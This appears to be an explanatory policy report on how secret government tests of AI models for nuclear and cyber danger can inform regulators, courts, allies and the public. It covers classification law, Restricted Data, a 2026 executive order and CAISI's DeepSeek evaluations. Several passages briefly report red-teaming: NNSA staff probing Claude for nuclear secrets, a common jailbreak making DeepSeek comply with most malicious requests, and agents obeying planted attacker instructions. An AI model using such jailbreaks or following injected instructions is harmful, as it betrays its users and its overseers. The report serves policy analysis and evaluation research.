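# Whether classified AI expertise can inform civilian regulation, public debate and international agreements

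## What a classified AI finding contains and who needs it

Governments test advanced AI models to learn whether they could help someone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, or break into a computer network. They run some of these tests in secret facilities and keep most of those results secret. A classified AI finding is one of these secret results. Legislators, judges, regulators, diplomats and voters must make decisions about the same models, mostly without seeing such findings.

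The secrecy arises because a tester checking a model's advice on bomb design needs to know the correct answer, which governments guard closely. The same is true of a flaw in widely used software that an intelligence agency has found and nobody has yet repaired. The people best placed to test a model for dangerous knowledge are therefore often those who already hold that knowledge as a state secret.

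### How information becomes classified

Most US government secrets rest on an executive order, which is a president's instruction to the federal agencies. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set four conditions for classifying a piece of information:

- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it.
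- The information falls under one of eight subjects, among them weapons of mass destruction, cryptology, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
- The official judges that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause "damage," Secret if "serious damage," and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage." An official in significant doubt is supposed to leave the information unclassified or choose the lower level. Officials may not classify anything to hide a mistake, spare someone embarrassment or restrain competition. These rules still hold. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system from within the National Archives, restated their basis in August 2026 in *Reforming the “Court of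 Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

The condition about government ownership or control matters a good deal for AI. When a company tests its own model for its own purposes, an alarming result does not turn into a classified one. When the government runs the test, or the company runs it on the government's behalf, officials can classify what comes out. (Nuclear weapons information follows a stricter statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which makes it secret from the moment it exists.)

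Few officials can make the initial decision to classify information. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists 1,661 with that authority: 694 up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret and 4 up to Confidential. An official's authority depends on both rank and department. The White House's *Original Classification Authority* (2009) allowed the Secretaries of Energy and Defense to classify information up to Top Secret but limited the Secretary of Commerce to Secret. The main civilian body for AI testing is in the Commerce Department, so under those terms only an official elsewhere in the government could classify one of its findings as Top Secret.

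Far more people classify second-hand, by summarizing or restating a classified source and carrying its markings over into the new document. They usually use a classification guide, a list of which elements of a subject are secret and at what level. AI test reports probably get most of their markings this way, and the guides vary in quality. In fiscal year 2024, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office reviewed nine guides and found fault with eight.

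Under Obama's order, authors must also mark which passages of a document are secret, so parts of a finding can be unclassified. Where practicable, they should move the secret passages into an addendum or write a version at the lowest classification level possible. The classification also has an expiry date, which is ten years away if the official cannot name an earlier one and up to 25 years away for more sensitive material. Developers replace AI models within months, so waiting that long for a finding would be of little help to regulators.

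### Clearance, need to know and compartments

A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. Investigators look into the person's background, an agency judges the results, and automated checks continue afterwards. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that one tier of investigation covers Confidential and Secret clearances, and a more demanding tier covers Top Secret and access to compartments. The GAO also found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate, and that much of what Congress and the public heard between 2020 and 2024 understated how long a clearance takes. A civilian regulator therefore has no reliable official figure for how long clearing its staff will take.

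ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) gives the last published count, which is for 2019, when 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information, 1.3 million of them at Top Secret. Hardly any of those people could read a given AI finding, because a clearance makes a person eligible for access but doesn't grant it.

The need-to-know requirement is the main limit on who can see a classified AI finding. Obama's order defines need to know as a determination, made within the executive branch, that someone requires specific information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function." The agencies that hold the information therefore decide whose work qualifies, and a citizen who just wants to be well informed never does. Agencies must also establish the need before they start the clearance paperwork, so an outside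 expert cannot get cleared in advance in case a relevant finding turns up. In an emergency that puts lives at imminent risk, an agency head may share classified information with people who have no clearance, but it stays classified.

A compartment further restricts access to a subset of classified information. It has its own access list, and a person who is not on the list cannot see the contents, whatever clearance they hold. Two analysts with Top Secret clearances can share an office while only one of them knows that a particular AI test took place. Under the order, one type of compartment is called a special access program. Unless the president decides otherwise, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the secretaries of Energy, Defense, State and Homeland Security, or their principal deputies can create one. They are supposed to do so only when a statute requires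 it, or when the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules would not protect it.

### Other kinds of secrecy

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or policy protects, such as personal records, police files and business data supplied by companies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) makes a "lawful Government purpose" the test for access, and this covers the legal authorities of state and local bodies as well as federal ones. Readers do not need a clearance. A state regulator that cannot see a Secret report might therefore receive a controlled one quite easily.

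Company secrets that a developer keeps in its own systems, and did not get from the government, fall outside the controlled category. When the developer lets officials examine an unreleased model, a contract protects that material. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), for instance, offered developers confidentiality and nondisclosure terms in return for early access. The contract guards against commercial harm. The company can waive that protection but not classification, and declassifying the result does not release the government from its promise to the company. Some AI findings will be under both restrictions, and someone who gets one lifted may not expect the other.

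### The bodies that test

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, tests AI models for nuclear and radiological knowledge with help from the national laboratories that design and maintain those weapons. It began with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, had run in a top secret environment.

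Since June 2026 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, has decided which AI models pass a secret threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, the benchmark behind that decision covers abilities such as finding or exploiting software flaws at scale.

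The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's civilian testing body. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do as well as what it will do. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who deal with national security risks from AI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments and bring the number of participating labs to five, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which earlier agreements covered. Microsoft has signed a parallel agreement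 with Britain's nearest equivalent, the government's AI Security Institute, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

### The five parts of a finding

Suppose one of these bodies knows of 40 unrepaired flaws, 16 in network routers and 24 in the controllers that run pumps and valves in factories. It sets up copies of the equipment on an isolated network and gives a new AI model, M, one day per flaw to break in without human help. The resulting finding has five parts.

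| Part | In the invented test |
|---|---|
| Fact of the test | The agency tested M for cyber skills in September |
| Verdict | M is over the threshold |
| Threshold | Successful break-ins on at least 24 of the 40 flaws |
| Score with its method | 26 of 40 (15 of the 16 router flaws, 11 of the 24 controller flaws), with M's safeguards removed |
| Test items | The 40 flaws, the products that contain them and the attacks that worked |

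The test items are the dangerous part of the finding because anyone who reads them can attack real routers and factories until manufacturers fix the flaws and owners install the fixes. Publishing the items would also ruin the test, since the next model could learn the answers from its training data. It would also show foreign intelligence services which weaknesses the agency knows about.

The verdict contains none of this. An attacker who learns that M is over the threshold still has no flaw to exploit and no attack to copy. If M is already on sale, he could have learned much the same by trying it. The verdict has some value to him if M is unreleased, because he learns that it is worth stealing. It also has some value if anyone can download M, because he learns which model to pick.

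Several published verdicts together can also reveal where a secret threshold lies. Suppose public tests already rank ten models by hacking skill, and the agency announces which of them exceeded its threshold. If the agency's test ranks the models in about the same order, the threshold must lie roughly between the strongest model below it and the weakest model above it. A verdict on a new model that falls between those two narrows the range further. Obama's order lets officials classify a compilation of harmless facts when the facts together reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

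Deciding who should see the threshold and the score is harder. If the threshold is published, developers will know what to aim for, including those who would like to finish just below it. An attacker who sees M's score broken down by product will know to go after routers. Yet without the score nobody can tell how firm the verdict is, because a model that succeeded on 39 of the 40 flaws would get the same one-word verdict as M, which succeeded on 26. If the 40 flaws are a fair sample of such flaws, M's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 50 to 78 percent, so M may have crossed the 60 percent threshold by luck.

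Even the existence of a test can be secret, and an agency may then refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. So far, agencies and companies have varied in how much they disclose. Anthropic announced the NNSA's tests of its model but disclosed no findings. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's part in the voluntary testing program without naming the companies in it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. CAISI disclosed much more about the Chinese model DeepSeek, publishing its conclusion that the model lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

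### Five audiences

Regulators have to tell companies what to do and defend the instruction when a company objects. In a crisis, a body that oversees power grids could act on the verdict alone. To write a lasting rule, it also needs the threshold, so that companies know what they have to comply with, and the score and method, so that it knows how far to trust the verdict. It doesn't need details of the flaws to judge M, though the manufacturers of the faulty equipment need them to make repairs.

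A legislature writes rules for models that do not exist yet, so the trend in scores across a dozen models matters more to it than M's exact score. Legislators also fund the testing and are supposed to supervise it, so they need to know which tests were run, what the verdicts were, and what threshold the agency set and why.

Courts may need the most detail. A judge considers a finding when somebody challenges a decision based on it. M's developer might argue, for example, that half the break-ins worked only because the testers left a password on the isolated network. The judge can't settle that from the finding's verdict alone, and would need the method and possibly some of the test items. In an ordinary trial, the developer's lawyers would see them too.

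An allied government wants to protect its own networks and run its own tests. The items themselves are valuable to it because it could use them to repeat the experiment on M or try it on a domestic model. Allies have their own clearance systems, so keeping the items secret is less of a worry than with the public. Sharing them is still awkward, because the 40 flaws may be in equipment the ally uses every day, and handing them over reveals how long the agency has known about them.

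The public needs the least detail. It needs to know that the test happened, what the verdict was, and roughly what the threshold means in plain words. It also needs a reason to believe the verdict, and currently has little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director both helps set the standard and judges models against it, with no outside validation. Because no voter can have a "need to know", a finding can lawfully reach the public only if an official declassifies it or it was never classified.

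The test items most deserve protection, and only the courts and the allies have much use for them. A good deal of the rest of a finding could in principle be shared. Whether it is depends on which parts can reach which audience, by what route, and how much of the finding is lost in the process.

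## Restricted Data rules and AI findings about nuclear weapons

Findings about nuclear weapons are the hardest for the government to release. With most secrets, an official chooses to classify a result and can later declassify it. In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress removed part of that choice for nuclear weapons by creating a separate category of secret called Restricted Data. A test of whether an AI model can help someone build a nuclear weapon is likely to produce Restricted Data.

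### What counts as Restricted Data

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which sets out how agencies apply the Act, defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Data on these subjects stop being Restricted Data only when officials declassify them or move them to a different category. The U.S. Code extends the already broad definition by counting the research behind a weapon's design as part of the design.

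In practice, the Energy Department has released a great deal of nuclear information. Its regulations presume that basic physics, civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear explosions are unclassified. Detailed bomb designs, including those of retired weapons, are presumed classified, as are the critical steps in making bomb material. A chatbot can therefore explain how a nuclear power station works, or what a bomb would do to a city, without revealing classified information.

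Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the practice to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, before the Atomic Energy Act existed. If a scientist at a weapons laboratory thinks of a better trigger, she has to protect the idea as a secret immediately, even if nobody else knows about it.

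This secrecy at birth is provisional. The director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data, and has 90 days after receiving a document that no existing guide covers. Until the director decides, everyone must treat the document as at least Secret. The director considers whether experts already know the information, whether it would help another country or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit public discussion. The director cannot classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

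### How the rules differ from ordinary classification

The Atomic Energy Act also covers information that private people produce, unlike the executive order behind most government secrets. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. They say the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

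Current regulations limit this power. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and the decision must be in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, but can leave out the details. The phrase "born secret" is therefore rather misleading when applied to private work, though it fairly describes work done for the government.

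Getting the information released is also harder. Section 142 of the Act allows publication only of data that would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Energy Department, which inherited the job from the Atomic Energy Commission, makes that judgment. Anyone, including a member of the public, can propose a release, but regulators and intelligence agencies cannot order one.

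Restricted Data also has no expiry date. Agencies automatically release many old secrets after a set number of years, and Congress wanted to prevent nuclear secrets from being released with them by mistake. The National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* require the Energy Secretary and the head of the archives to draw up a plan to prevent this. Leaked information stays classified, though the Energy Department will consider declassifying it if the leak is credible.

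A smaller difference is in how documents are marked. The executive order requires authors to show which passages are classified, while the nuclear regulations only permit it, so an unclassified conclusion can be harder to extract from a document containing nuclear secrets. The regulations do recommend moving classified material into an addendum when it is important to give the public as much as possible.

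The Department of Energy's *zero based regulating* (2026) set the Restricted Data regulations to expire five years after July 13, 2026 unless extended, though the department promised to withdraw the change if it received significant objections. If the regulations expired, the Atomic Energy Act would still keep the data secret, but the country would lose the published criteria for releasing it and the rule that only the department's top two officials can make decisions about private work.

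The Energy Department issues its own clearances. A Q clearance makes someone eligible for Restricted Data up to Top Secret, and an L clearance only up to Confidential. Section 143 of the Act lets Defense Department staff and members of the armed forces see the data they need for their duties under their own department's clearance procedures. The Commerce Department has no equivalent provision, so a CAISI tester with an ordinary Top Secret clearance would normally need a Q or an L as well.

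### Formerly Restricted Data

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, including where particular weapons are deployed. The Energy and Defense departments have jointly moved it out of the Restricted Data category so that the armed forces can handle it much like other military secrets.

Neither the Energy Department nor the Defense Department can release Formerly Restricted Data alone. Each has a stake in the decision, because the information began as a weapons secret held by the Energy Department and describes forces that the Defense Department commands. Under the Act, the president settles any disagreement over releasing Restricted Data about military use. The easier handling of Formerly Restricted Data applies only within the United States, because allies can receive it only under the special agreements that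 govern nuclear secrets.

An AI finding could fall into this category if, for example, testers asked a model to work out from satellite photographs and news reports where certain warheads are stored, and it located most of them correctly. A regulator who wanted to make that result public would have to persuade two departments, one of which is responsible for guarding the warheads.

### Whether a model's output can be Restricted Data

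If a model correctly explains an unpublished step in building a hydrogen bomb, the legal status of its answer under the regulations seems to depend on who was running the model.

| Who ran the model | Likely status of the answer |
|---|---|
| Government staff in a government facility | Restricted Data from the start, since the government produced it |
| A contractor testing for the government | Restricted Data from the start, for the same reason |
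| The developer, testing for its own purposes | Private work, which needs a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary |
| A member of the public at home | Private work, as for the developer |

Zhang and Henderson read the Act more strictly. In their view, a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data whoever is using it, even if it pieced the instructions together from public sources. The Act makes it a crime to communicate such data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

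The strict reading is based on the Act's wording, and the softer one on the procedure the Energy Department has bound itself to use. A developer would be unwise to rely on the softer reading, because the department could issue a written decision at any time. The developer would also struggle to tell whether its model had produced Restricted Data, because a wrong answer about bomb physics can look as convincing as a right one, and the people who can tell them apart work for the government.

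Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to the model. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. If a developer publishes them and users can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights might be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be. This distinction depends on the filters working, and Zhang and Henderson call such safeguards "fairly porous". If officials decided that a published model contained Restricted Data, it would stay formally secret even though copies were on thousands of private computers.

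A government evaluator's notes are a clearer case. If they might contain Restricted Data, the evaluator must protect them at the highest level they could turn out to need. A person specially trained to classify such material must review the notes before they leave the team, or after 180 days if the team still has them.

Notes that contain no physics can also be classified. Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten questions about bomb design and writes down only that answers 1 to 9 were correct and answer 10 was wrong. The model's answers alone are of limited use to someone who cannot check them, but together with the note they provide nine confirmed facts. The nuclear regulations, like Obama's order, let officials classify such combinations. The regulations also forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or correcting suspected secrets that appear in open literature, since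 any comment reveals what is true.

A nuclear score is more sensitive than a hacking score because hardly anyone can test whether a bomb design works, whereas anyone with the right router can test a model's attack on that router. This makes the evaluator's judgment of a bomb design valuable. A developer who keeps a record of the model's answers has the most to gain from a detailed score sheet, which is awkward because the developer also has to fix the model.

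Publishing a rough result should cause less trouble than publishing a detailed one. The regulations presume that the fact, time and place of US nuclear tests are unclassified, as is a range for the size of the explosion, such as "less than 20 kilotons". The Energy Department could treat AI tests the same way, announcing that a test took place and which of three or four broad bands the model fell into. The Act does not appear to rule this out, provided the bands are too wide to confirm any particular answer.

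### The Progressive case

Because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, it is uncertain how far the US government can use the Atomic Energy Act to silence private people. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) identify only one case in which a court squarely addressed born secrets, *United States v. Progressive* (1979).

The case began when the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish his article, and the government sued to stop it. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in ideas "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A federal district court, with some apprehension, blocked publication while the case went on.

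No higher court reviewed that order. Another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter about the bomb, and the government dropped its case because there was little left to protect. The ruling does not bind other courts, and nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would have upheld it.

The government would find it hard to argue its case there. The order was a prior restraint, meaning it stopped speech before it happened, and courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher draw the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test requires proof that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The district court thought the recipe for a hydrogen bomb met this test, but a vague hint from a chatbot might not.

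Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the parts of an AI system differently under the First Amendment. They think it probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, and a model's answers, as an extension of the user's own speech. They doubt that it protects weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read. On this view, the government could more easily restrict the release of a model that contained bomb secrets than ban an article explaining them.

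Criminal cases have not settled the matter either. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008, had passed on roughly 150 documents that included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher suggest that such prosecutions are rare partly because proving in open court that a secret leaked can mean revealing more of it.

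The Progressive case also matters to proposals for a new category of born secrets covering AI research itself, such as methods for training more capable models. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a law to create one. They also think it would be harder to defend in court than the nuclear version, because the government could point to what hydrogen bombs do in 1979, but AI research had caused no comparable disaster when they wrote.

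They are more optimistic about a licensing system for releasing models. Courts can accept licensing that restricts speech if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. A secret threshold would fit badly with the requirement for clear standards, because developers would not be allowed to read the standard they had to meet.

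### Whether federal law blocks state rules

Federal law may hinder states that want to regulate nuclear risks from AI. Zhang and Henderson cite SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have made developers liable if their models supplied new or non-public information that led directly to mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

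Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when the two conflict. It can also do so when Congress has taken over a whole area of regulation, which is called field preemption. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Atomic Energy Act already controls the spread of nuclear weapons information and has no savings clause expressly preserving state law. A court might therefore decide that states cannot regulate what AI models reveal about nuclear weapons.

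The argument is plausible but narrow. It doesn't affect state rules on biological weapons or hacking, because the Act covers neither. It is also weaker against a state law that requires developers to publish a safety plan or report accidents, since such a law doesn't control nuclear information. It is strongest where a state would have to decide whether a particular answer revealed a nuclear secret. Even if the state won in court, it could not judge the answer without the Energy Department's help, and people with access to Restricted Data are not free to comment.

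Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets, and to set up a process that any developer can use. They argue that informal conversations with officials might be enough for a few large companies, but that smaller developers are approaching the same thresholds.

### From a secret test to a public product

Anthropic is one of the large companies with such a channel, through the NNSA's tests of its Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, by August 2025 the company and the agency had spent more than a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. That month they announced a classifier, a program that separates concerning conversations from harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email.

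According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. They used what they learned to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that a conversation is about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.

The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. The NNSA supplied some examples, Anthropic generated hundreds more and ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

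The indicator list is the part that the NNSA shared with Anthropic, which describes it as "developed at a classification level such that it could be shared with our team". The wording suggests a controlled but unclassified document, although it could also describe a classified one that only cleared employees could read. Either way, the NNSA wrote the list to be shared with Anthropic's team, which was probably much easier than declassifying a test report afterwards.

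Of the finding's five parts, the only public one is that the test took place. Anthropic got a tool that it could use without learning why each indicator was on the list, and it planned to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A legislator or regulator reading the announcement would learn how well the classifier worked in a test, but not how much Claude knew about building nuclear weapons.

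### What the published figures show

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Nobody published the split between harmful and harmless prompts, but the reported rates imply that about 73 percent were harmful.

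Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. Those mistakes were 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. A test with 316 prompts fits all the published figures:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
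| Harmless prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The result on harmless prompts therefore rests on only about 85 examples. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 85 of them about one time in twenty, so the test cannot rule out a false alarm rate that high. Even 150 harmless prompts, half of a 300-prompt test, could not have ruled out a rate of about 2 percent.

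A false alarm rate of a few percent matters because harmful conversations are so rare. If people had 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and 10 were about building a weapon, a 3.5 percent false alarm rate would mean the classifier flags about 3,500 harmless conversations along with 9 or 10 harmful ones. A person or another program would then have to pick out the harmful ones.

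In Anthropic's trial on a share of real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic says a second system, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately alarming questions that Anthropic's own testers sent to Claude without knowing the classifier was running. Anthropic gave no numbers for either result.

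The detection rate is uncertain too. With 12 misses in 231, the true miss rate on prompts of this kind could be between about 3 and 9 percent. It could well be higher for a spy who disguises his questions, because Anthropic describes its synthetic prompts as clear examples. The repeated rounds of adjustment may also have inflated the detection rate, if the final test used prompts similar to those from earlier rounds.

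Outsiders can redo the arithmetic, but they cannot check whether the indicators identify conversations that would really help someone build a bomb. That part of the work is secret, and only the NNSA and people with similar knowledge can judge it.

### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to protect.

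Anthropic's case for the classifier is largely about the future. The company argues that power reactors and nuclear weapons rely on the same physics, and that developers need to monitor what their models can explain as the models become more capable.

Khlaaf's argument assumes that a model cannot work out a secret missing from its training data. The history of born secrets counts against that. Phillips designed a bomb from public information, and Morland learned enough from interviews and open sources that the government took a magazine to court. A model trained on most of the public physics literature starts with more material than either of them had. Zhang and Henderson share this concern, particularly about AI systems that can do research on their own.

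She could still be right about the Claude models of 2025, which may not have been good enough at physics to do what Morland did. The NNSA spent a year testing whether they were. If it found that Claude could give no useful help, the classifier was a precaution against later models; otherwise, it was urgently needed. The NNSA could show which was true by publishing its result, even as a broad rating, without revealing anything about how to build a bomb.

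## Classified benchmarks and the civilian regulator

Congress made nuclear findings secret by law, while findings about hacking are secret mainly because of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. His officials have since withheld more than the order requires, leaving civilian agencies with little of the evidence they would need to write a rule.

### What the order makes secret

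Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework. The Treasury Secretary leads the work with the directors of the NSA and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order does not mention CAISI, which is part of NIST.

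The "classified benchmarking process" is meant to measure a model's hacking ability and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defense officials. The Commerce Secretary is not among the officials consulted. The wording leaves it unclear whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, applies it to each model or does both, though Tech Policy Press assumes that the director makes the final decision on each model.

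Officials may share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", a phrase the order does not explain. Developers have no right to see how their own models did. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A company that disputes the label cannot appeal under the order, which creates no rights enforceable against the government. Regulators, legislators and judges are not listed as recipients. Officials could brief them under the ordinary rules on clearance and need to know, but section 3 does not require this.

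Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it.

The order therefore classifies the benchmarking process, which presumably includes the test items, the scores and the threshold. It does not classify the framework, and it does not specify whether the verdict on a particular model is secret.

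Section 3 also states that it does not authorize a mandatory licensing system. That limit applies only to section 3, so officials can still restrict a model under other laws, as they did ten days later.

The NSA may be able to disclose its benchmark's test items separately. Section 2 of the order creates a clearinghouse in which officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. Through it, the NSA could send manufacturers the flaws it uses as test items without revealing that they came from an AI test. The order doesn't require this, and the agency would need new flaws for the benchmark after sending them.

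### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Officials went through the document with AI companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details.

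Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log their access. Several officials, rather than one office, would share the reviewing. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release, which should make the tests realistic but leaves little time to fix any problems found.

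This definition differs from the order's, which is based on hacking ability and does not exclude open models (those anyone can download). An open model could pass the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials are considering adding open models later.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it. By then, a lawsuit to obtain the framework had produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

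### What CAISI published

CAISI's reports show how much of a finding a government can release. Its first study of the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the American models. When carrying out tasks for a user as agents, DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

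The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". A reader might reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published a result that favored China. Its second DeepSeek report is somewhat reassuring because it was more favorable to DeepSeek in places, finding DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had also chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result.

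The main finding of that report, which appeared on May 1, 2026, was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and two American models suggest where the difference came from:

| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
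| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek's model looked nearly level on the first two tests and well behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has kept private. The model may have seen the public questions in training, but that cannot fully explain the results, since it also did badly on the public hacking puzzles. The first two tests may be too easy to separate the best models.

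To combine the scores, CAISI used a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the model's chance of success. Every 200 extra points of ability triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task where V4 Pro had a 50 percent chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. Readers can learn this without seeing any PortBench questions.

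### The instruction to stop

In June 2026, within days of the executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, links the instruction to concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Anthropic had at first given one such model, Mythos, only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding software flaws. Members of Congress from both parties, including Senator Budd, wrote to ask about the halt (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

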